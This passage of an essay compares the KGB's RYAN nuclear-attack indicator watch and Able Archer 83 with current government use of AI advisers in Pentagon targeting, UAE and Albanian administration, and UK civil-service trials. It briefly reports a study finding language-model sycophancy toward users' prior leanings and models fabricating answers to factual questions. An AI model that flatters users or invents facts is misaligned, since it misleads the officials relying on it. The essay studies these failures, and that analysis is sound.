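A long list also produces alarms by chance. Suppose each of the 226 covered indicators has a 2 percent chance of appearing in any month for some innocent reason, independently of the others. The watchers will see between four and five signs in an average month, and only about one month in a hundred will have none. They would need a rule for how many signs, or which ones, amount to a warning. Fischer, commenting in Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a study of the East German files, found no sign that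 either service had ranked or weighted the indicators. In 1986, the Stasi was still planning to choose its "key indicators".

*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that General Lev Shapkin, a senior KGB officer, warned the East Germans that August not to let a large number of indicators deceive them. He also pointed out that about a third of American nuclear forces were always ready, so a real decision to attack might produce few of the expected signs, and a month with few signs was therefore little reassurance.

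The watch was much less computerized than the model. Shapkin said the KGB wanted technology that could evaluate reports as they arrived, but warned, based on Soviet experience, that poorly designed computer projects might never be finished. Two years later, the Stasi still had to work out how to use computers for the task. The officers' reports may never have reached the database of 40,000 elements, though the American board wrote as if they fed the same system.

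### Reports their authors doubted

Gordievsky described the watch as a vicious circle. Moscow required its officers abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more.

The board gives several examples from London. An officer reported a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on the list, and in March 1984 Moscow singled out this report as especially interesting. That month the office also sent an urgent cable, marked "of strategic importance," about a cruise missile exercise, using information from a British newspaper. A junior officer sent another cable after listening to a BBC report. None of the London officers who worked on the watch believed an attack was close, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken.

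KGB officers made this worse by usually not naming their sources. Suppose Moscow initially thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the United States is preparing an attack. Each month, a newspaper prints a worrying story that is twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if one is not. KGB officers in three capitals report the story, and Moscow mistakes their reports for three independent pieces of evidence.

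| | Chance of an attack if Moscow counts each story once | If Moscow counts it three times |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| After one month | 2% | 7% |
| After two months | 4% | 39% |
| After three months | 7% | 84% |

The KGB's officers were almost certain to confirm Moscow's fears, because they had a list of things to find and got praise for finding them. They were not an independent check like the separate sensors that exposed the American false alarms.

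Like Soviet factory managers, these officers told their superiors what they wanted to hear. The feedback loop differed from the one in Vietnam because reporting a blood drive did not itself make London more dangerous. The reports were dangerous because Soviet forces might act on them and alarm the Americans in turn.

It is uncertain how strongly the loop affected Soviet leaders. Much of the detail comes from Gordievsky, who knew what London sent but not how the Politburo used it. East German spies inside NATO headquarters also gave the leaders detailed knowledge of the alliance's alert procedures, which were designed to detect a Soviet attack. According to Fischer, this did not reassure the two services, which declared that the West could use the same procedures to attack.

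Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, later wrote that he had found these war games "a burdensome waste of time." His memoir appeared in 1997, when this was easy to say, and Fischer shows that it is unreliable on other subjects. Whatever he thought at the time, Wolf helped build an elaborate East German version of the watch. His case suggests that skepticism among senior officials did little to stop the reports, because an official could doubt the program and still obey the order.

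### Able Archer

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the imaginary war, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes. NATO held the exercise every year, but the 1983 version used a new message format and simulated every stage of alert, while earlier ones had started at the highest stage. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

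The Soviet military reacted in unusual ways. According to the board, Soviet air forces stopped nearly all flights except intelligence missions from November 4 to 10, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. The Soviets also flew over 36 reconnaissance missions, significantly more than in earlier years. The alert apparently ended on November 11.

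The board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, but it found the depth of their concern hard to gauge. American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war. The board believed that Soviet officials were unsure what NATO was doing and took precautions. In Soviet exercises, NATO always attacked under cover of a large training maneuver, before its forces were fully ready, and Soviet plans for a preemptive attack on NATO used the same trick.

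Fischer also judged in his 1997 study that the fear was real, though he thought it exaggerated and did not believe the two countries had been in a crisis likely to lead to nuclear war. The National Security Archive (2018) published further evidence of the fear, including a speech by Andropov from the Ukrainian KGB archives that mentions a real risk of war. It concluded that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo had feared a first strike during the exercise "to varying degrees."

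Several historians reject the idea of a near miss. Miles (2020) argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the watch was "nowhere near operational" at the time and that Warsaw Pact observers were calm about the exercise. Mark Kramer, Vojtech Mastny and others, using Eastern archives and interviews, also argue that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise was a cover for an attack and never considered striking first.

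They have good evidence of what leaders said in private. In July 1981, two months after his speech to the KGB, Andropov told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war." He thought it wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting, but added that he might be wrong. At a Politburo meeting in May 1983, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko said he thought the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. The East German files also fit Miles's argument about the watch. On the day Able Archer began, a Stasi general sent a summary of talks in which the KGB's head of foreign intelligence had said there were still no central decisions on how to run the watch.

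KGB officers in London had been collecting indicators since before the exercise, so "nowhere near operational" goes a little too far. Gordievsky also said that on November 8 or 9 Moscow sent its offices in Western Europe an urgent telegram reporting an alert at American bases that had not happened. If he was right, the watch was working well enough to spread a false report. But his word is the only evidence for the telegram, and its text has never appeared.

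The two sides partly describe different people. The board relied heavily on what military units did, while Miles relies more on what leaders said. A commander can load bombs as a precaution while the foreign minister thinks an attack is unlikely, so both kinds of evidence can be accurate. The evidence supports the view that parts of the Soviet military were seriously worried, but not the claim that the Politburo was about to launch an attack. Censors removed much of the board's section on Soviet military moves, so outsiders cannot fully check how unusual the alert was.

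Fischer later moved closer to the skeptics' view. After reading the East German files, he wrote that the harsh tone of the KGB's cables had mesmerized him and others, and that the Soviets had been nervous "but not to the point of shaking in their boots."

### The risk of dismissing the fear

In 1984 American intelligence agencies twice concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict and that their warnings were propaganda. President Reagan was less sure. According to the National Security Archive, he called the events "really scary" after reading a memorandum in June 1984 in which CIA Director William Casey described a "stunning array of indicators."

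The board mainly criticized the agencies for settling on a single explanation. It wanted them to present three: the Soviets were spreading propaganda, they were exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle at home, or they were truly afraid. The board also wanted analysts to estimate how likely each was and how dangerous it would be to wrongly reject it.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the fear is real. Ignoring a real fear could lead to war, so the analyst rates that harm at 100, and rates the harm of toning down exercises for no reason at 5. The expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20 from ignoring the fear and 0.8 × 5 = 4 from toning down the exercises. The analyst should therefore recommend caution, even though the fear is probably not real.

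Andropov could have used the same reasoning to justify the watch, since detecting a surprise attack was worth a great deal of effort even if the chance of one was small. But some precautions are safer than others. Toning down an exercise makes war less likely if the other side is afraid, whereas loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft may make it more likely.

### After the scare

By early 1985, according to the board's sources, the KGB no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously. The model's score had been near 40, and a quick recovery seems unlikely because the Soviet economy was in serious trouble in 1984, although the board gives no later figures. This suggests that the score was not the main cause of the fear, which would otherwise probably have lasted while the score stayed low. The board attributed the change mostly to people and events. The expected attack had not come, and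 the watch had apparently found no solid evidence of one. Two of the most suspicious military leaders had also gone. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov had lost his post as chief of the General Staff, and Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov had died.

The board attributed the Soviet reaction to Able Archer to bad relations with the United States, Andropov's serious illness and the Soviet belief that an attack would begin as an exercise. The model does not appear in the uncensored part of the board's explanation. The score most likely gave some support to leaders who were already worried and would have been worried without it. There is no good evidence that it calmed anyone.

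The KGB kept watching for signs of a surprise nuclear attack after the fear of one had eased. In July 1984, when officers in London were starting to find Moscow's instructions routine, it set up a new division for the work, with 50 of the program's 300 positions. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has a KGB report from as late as April 1989 on signs of a surprise attack. By then the reports had become calmer in tone. One described the 1987 Able Archer exercise as a simulation, and another, from that September, covered the elimination of NATO missiles under a title about a sudden nuclear attack. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, called the program "window dressing" and said it amounted to regular reports that some country was not planning to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days.

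## Whether today's AI advisers escape the old failures

KGB employees had to turn the state of the world into numbers that their computer could use. A language model can read a ministry's reports as they are and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. By late 2026 several governments were using such models as advisers or had announced plans to, but what these governments wanted from the models was quite different.

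### A thousand targets in a day

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, signed a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) lists seven projects, including Agent Network, which is meant to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps, will scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options "within seconds." The department promises that commanders will make every decision and that the system will not select or strike targets by itself, which makes it a decision aid. Like the nuclear pledges, this promise covers who decides but not how much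 that person can check.

Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting, is already widely used. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. Between those months, the United States fought a campaign against Iran, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) adds that the command running the campaign used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven. It generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

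That is one target every 86 seconds. If an officer spent 15 minutes checking each one, the first day's list would keep more than ten officers busy around the clock. At 5,000 targets a day, a rate Kane and Chaudhry cite for the program since then, checking them would take more than 50 officers.

These figures measure output but do not show how many targets were correct, or whether striking them helped achieve the purpose of the war. Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which draws on a project at two American commands, promises to cut planning time by 36 percent. This is the seller's own number, and a faster plan can be a worse one. Hegseth wanted initial demonstrations of all seven projects within six months, but, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed this deadline and had not said where the projects stood.

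### A cabinet, a minister and a civil service

The cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an AI adviser for its own use on September 2, 2026. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reported that 32 AI assistants would analyze policies and laws, assess their likely effects, study other countries' practices and make recommendations. They would also check whether officials carried out the cabinet's decisions. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said he wanted "faster and more accurate decisions."

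Ministers still make the decisions, so this software is also a decision aid. But when it recommends a policy and then monitors it, it is partly evaluating its own advice, much as American officers in Vietnam evaluated their own work when they scored their districts. Unlike the officers, the software has no career to protect, but if it misses a drawback when recommending a policy, it may well miss it again when reviewing the results.

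Later that month the government of Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, held its first council meeting with an AI platform. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reported that AI tools shaped the discussion of important public programs. In November the federal cabinet presented another platform, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Officials can easily measure whether they are deciding faster, but accuracy is harder to measure. For example, the meeting that approved the AI adviser also approved a national ecotourism policy, and it is not clear what would make such a decision accurate.

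In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a virtual assistant called Diella as a minister and said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders to stop corruption. By November 2026 he was promising less. In a speech on a new purchasing system, he said his government was ready to start building the electronic part. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, which published the speech, reported that people would keep making the decisions. Diella was still "being prepared" to gather each company's records from more than 40 public registers and to help with technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reported that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join it.

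Rama also said that only 23 percent of Albanian contracts had a single bidder in 2025, compared with 32.3 percent in the European Union, and that contracts awarded without open competition had fallen from 31 percent of the total in 2012 to 2.4 percent. None of this was due to Diella, which was not yet doing the work, but the figures are a useful baseline for judging it later. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* relays a report by a network of investigative journalists that the agency that created Diella was under investigation over rigged tenders.

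British officials asked for more ordinary help. More than 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, for three months to draft documents and summarize meetings. Policy officials also used it to cut through jargon and handle public consultations. Microsoft's *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly two weeks* estimates a saving of almost two weeks per person per year, based on users' own reports of their time. Baldwin's *Government trial shows AI use saves civil servants two weeks per year* notes that some users found Copilot weaker on nuanced material, which is a large part of policy work.

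### What the old forms left out

There is a good argument that the Cold War record no longer applies, because the old systems could use only the information their designers had asked for. A Soviet planning table had no space for what a foreman knew about his press, but if the foreman wrote it in a maintenance log, an AI adviser could find it there. This answers part of Hayek's objection, but not the part about knowledge the foreman never writes down or cannot put into words.

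The hamlet forms would have benefited even more. Instead of picking grades, an American adviser could have written that a hamlet was quiet because its chief was paying the Viet Cong to leave it alone. Nobody in Saigon could have read thousands of such accounts every month, but a language model could, and it would not have had to treat a lack of attacks as good news.

AI advisers could also make lying harder. Suppose a factory reports that it has 90 units of steel, but its suppliers' delivery notes add up to 100 and it has no record of using the other ten. Soviet planners lacked the staff to make millions of such comparisons. Diella's access to more than 40 registers is meant to allow similar checks, and a company that wanted to deceive it might have to falsify its tax records as well as its bid.

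Wiener's warning about machines that take instructions literally also needs updating. His war-game machine had no information about what people wanted except the score, whereas a current model has been trained on a great deal of writing about what people want. If an official asked it to maximize a score that ignored civilian deaths, it could well point out the omission, which the old programs could not have done. The model might not do this every time, and language models playing wargames have followed some very poor scoring rules.

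### Eighty-three percent

Finally, AI now beats experts at some tasks that most people would call judgment. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system imitates a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. The researchers gave it 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. It starts with little information and has to decide what to ask for next, and each test has a price. These were the shares of correct diagnoses:

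| | Hard published cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians with reference materials | 36% | 47% |
| Physicians without them | 22% | |

The physicians were generalists. Hospitals usually give cases this hard to specialists or teams, which the study did not test, and the gap would probably be smaller against them. The simulation also did not show what happens to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* points out. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston. In a separate study in Science, summarized in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), an older OpenAI model also outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases.

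This result seriously challenges the view that machines can handle only complete data. Unlike SAGE, which could not request a missing fact, MAI-DxO can work out which one to request next, at least in medicine. A minister deciding which report to commission next, and when to stop, faces a somewhat similar problem.

The researchers could mark the answers because the published medical cases had known diagnoses, but nobody can look up whether a sanction would have worked. A government may also change its plans once it learns what its opponent expects, whereas a diagnosis does not change how a tumor behaves. Dubarle raised this problem about people and forecasts in 1948, and better models do not remove it.

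The 83 percent is also only a score for diagnosis. Whether an 80-year-old patient should have a risky operation depends on what the patient wants from the time left, and most major government decisions resemble that choice more than a diagnosis. The study is therefore good evidence that an AI adviser could help officials work out what is happening, but much weaker evidence that it could tell them what to do about it.

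### The goal and the data

The first reason to think the old record still applies is that officials still choose the goal. Hegseth ordered his staff to measure how quickly each project puts AI into service, how much people use it and how it affects missions. These measures will largely determine future funding, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. The effect on missions would be the most informative measure, but usage is much easier to count. An officer who wants to keep an exercise funded will have a reason to use Maven whether or not it helps, and that use will make AI look popular. Similar pressure affected body counts and hamlet grades.

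Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means making AI do what people intend. The case for SAGE also rested on speed. That argument may be right in a battle against an enemy that uses the same tools, but it is less convincing for planning a campaign months ahead, when there is time to test the planner.

He also wants models to give "objectively truthful responses", much as Soviet reformers once hoped for a truth-telling computer. His department is to write benchmarks for this. That should work for questions such as the range of a missile. But nobody knows whether Iran will give in, and the people who write a benchmark for that question will have to supply an answer anyway.

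Subordinates still supply much of the data that AI advisers use. Comparing records catches a lie only if somebody recorded the truth, and when a factory manager hides a machine's spare capacity, no delivery note shows it. An AI adviser that reads ten thousand reports from officials who are afraid of their minister will produce an excellent summary of those reports, but it will leave out whatever the officials were unwilling to write.

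The remaining worry is that an AI adviser will tell leaders what they already believe. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices about matters such as investing, giving to others and public policy. The participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a language model. The model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning.

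Even so, the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, the equivalent of about three points on an IQ scale. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82 percent had expected the opposite. The likely explanation is that the model flattered people but also told them things they had not considered, and on questions with a right answer it made them slightly more accurate. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the model to flatter people more, the benefit shrank and participants found the model less useful.

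This is good evidence against the simplest form of the worry. But a head of government is in a different position, because aides choose the system, write its instructions and decide which answers to pass on. They also know what the leader wants to hear and, like the KGB's officers in London, may say it even if they don't believe it. An aide could ask an AI adviser for the case in favor of an invasion, get an honest answer, and pass it on without the case against.

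### Officials with and without AI

The best way to settle these arguments would be to give AI advice to some officials and not to others, then compare their decisions. The few trials that exist have mostly tested smaller tasks. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, randomly assigned 143 employees of the Central Bank of Ireland to work with or without AI. On questions about a complicated document, those with AI gave 17 percent better answers and improved their completion time by 34 percent. On a data analysis task, their work was 12 percent worse and no faster. An official who had tried AI only on documents could therefore have reasonably but mistakenly trusted it with the data.

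Officials' own opinions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In another randomized trial, examiners worked through real past cases with an AI system that helped them find facts. They rated it highly, but it did not improve the quality or efficiency of their work. This result is a reason to be cautious about the British estimate of two weeks saved. It also suggests that a trial of AI tools for evidence-based policymaking, which was due to begin in August 2026, would be better with more ambitious main outcomes than participants' attitudes, their reported practice and how much they use the platform.

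Researchers should also record what officials stop doing once they have advice. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows mathematically that accurate advice can lead a sensible person to worse decisions, because it reduces their effort to learn more. Suppose a minister thinks a program is equally likely to succeed or fail. A field study would raise the minister's chance of making the right choice to 95 percent, but it is expensive, so the minister will order it only if it adds at least 20 points. Without advice, the study adds 45 points and the minister orders it. If an AI adviser is already right 80 percent of the time, the study would add only 15 points, so the minister skips it and makes the right choice 80 percent of the time instead of 95.

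| Accuracy of the AI adviser | Gain from also ordering the study | Does the minister order it? | Chance of the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 45 points | Yes | 95% |
| 70% | 25 points | Yes | 95% |
| 80% | 15 points | No | 80% |
| 97% | None | No | 97% |

An AI adviser that is right 80 percent of the time can do more harm than one that is right 70 percent, because it is just accurate enough for a minister to skip commissioning a study. The minister saves money and isn't being foolish. But the public is worse off if it would rather have paid for the study, and testing only the adviser's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

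### Rules nobody wrote

The old systems were better in one respect, because people could read the rules of a program like RAND's Red Agent. Even the hamlet system's secret weights existed on paper, which let economists recalculate the scores decades later. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read them as a set of rules.

The difference is one of degree, since no single person could follow all of SAGE's program either. Auditors can also test a model from the outside, for example by submitting the same target file a hundred times, changing only whether a building is called a warehouse or a school, and counting how often the recommendation changes. This would show what the model does in those cases, but not why, or what it would do with a file unlike those tested.

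Testing of this kind takes time, but Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. If testers needed 90 days to learn how a model fails, they would finish two months after officers had started relying on it, and a newer model might already have replaced it. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may do much better, but the range is wide enough to justify testing each one separately.

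Replacing models frequently also makes mistakes harder to investigate. Someone who wants to know in 2030 why Maven recommended a building as a target in March 2026 will need the exact model, its instructions and the data it received that day. If the company has retired the model and nobody kept a copy, historians of this war will have less evidence than historians of Vietnam, who had the tapes.

### A supplier's terms

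The other change for the worse is that governments often rent their AI advisers from private companies. Companies such as IBM helped build the old systems too, but the Air Force had SAGE's computers in its own buildings and could have the program rewritten when it wanted different rules. A company that sells access to a language model trains it mostly for other customers, decides when to replace it and may restrict how people use it.

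The Pentagon learned this in its dispute with Anthropic, which tried to enforce limits on the use of Claude. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department had authorized only one company to supply advanced models for its most classified networks. On May 1, 2026, after the dispute, it raised the number to eight. Hegseth's strategy also requires new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use." In August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

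Having more suppliers makes it less likely that one company's decision will leave the military without a model, but it does not guarantee independent advice. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may share mistakes. The department also depends heavily on Palantir for Maven, the system that connects the models to its data. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Hegseth's strategy calls for designs that let the military swap one company's component for another's, which would reduce this dependence if suppliers comply.

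It is unclear whether a government should always win a dispute with an AI company over what the company's model may do. A company that refuses some uses limits an elected government, but it may also be the only outsider able to object. Smaller countries have a harder problem, because a foreign supplier must obey its own government's laws and might have to cut off service in a crisis between the two countries.

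### What governments could check

How much this matters depends on whether officials can find out that the adviser was wrong. For some uses they can find out quickly and easily, but for others they may never know.

| Use | What could reveal a mistake | When |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact in a long document | The document | Within minutes |
| Forecasting whether troops will move | Whether they moved | Within weeks |
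| Evaluating bids for a contract | Price, finished work, successful appeals | Within a few years |
| Identifying a military target | Evidence of what was there | Within days, or never |
| Recommending a national policy | A comparison with what would otherwise have happened | After years, and people will dispute it |
| Judging whether a threat deterred an attack | Usually nothing | Possibly never |

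Project Grant, one of Hegseth's seven projects, belongs in the last row. It is supposed to move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results." But if an enemy does not attack, the project's staff will have the same difficulty as SAGE's defenders in showing that their work was the reason.

Procurement is much more promising. Albania could let Diella help with a random half of its tenders. If Diella reduced the share of tenders with a single bidder from 23 to 18 percent, a trial with about 1,000 tenders in each half would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A national government may hold that many tenders within a year or two. Officials would also have to compare prices and finished work, since a company can easily arrange for a friend to submit a losing bid.

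A cabinet cannot run such a trial on its largest decisions. Suppose AI advice would raise the share that turn out well from 50 to 60 percent, an enormous improvement. A trial with the same chance of detecting it would need about 385 decisions made with AI and 385 made without. A cabinet that makes 50 major decisions a year would take more than 15 years to collect them, and by then it would have replaced its AI adviser many times.

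Cabinets could learn more from the forecasts behind their decisions. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants play city managers who make a forecast, see advice from an AI or a human expert, and then make a final forecast. Real officials could do the same with next year's tax revenue or the number of applicants for a new benefit. They would make hundreds of forecasts a year, and they could tell from a few years of records whether the advice had made them more accurate and on which subjects they should have ignored it.
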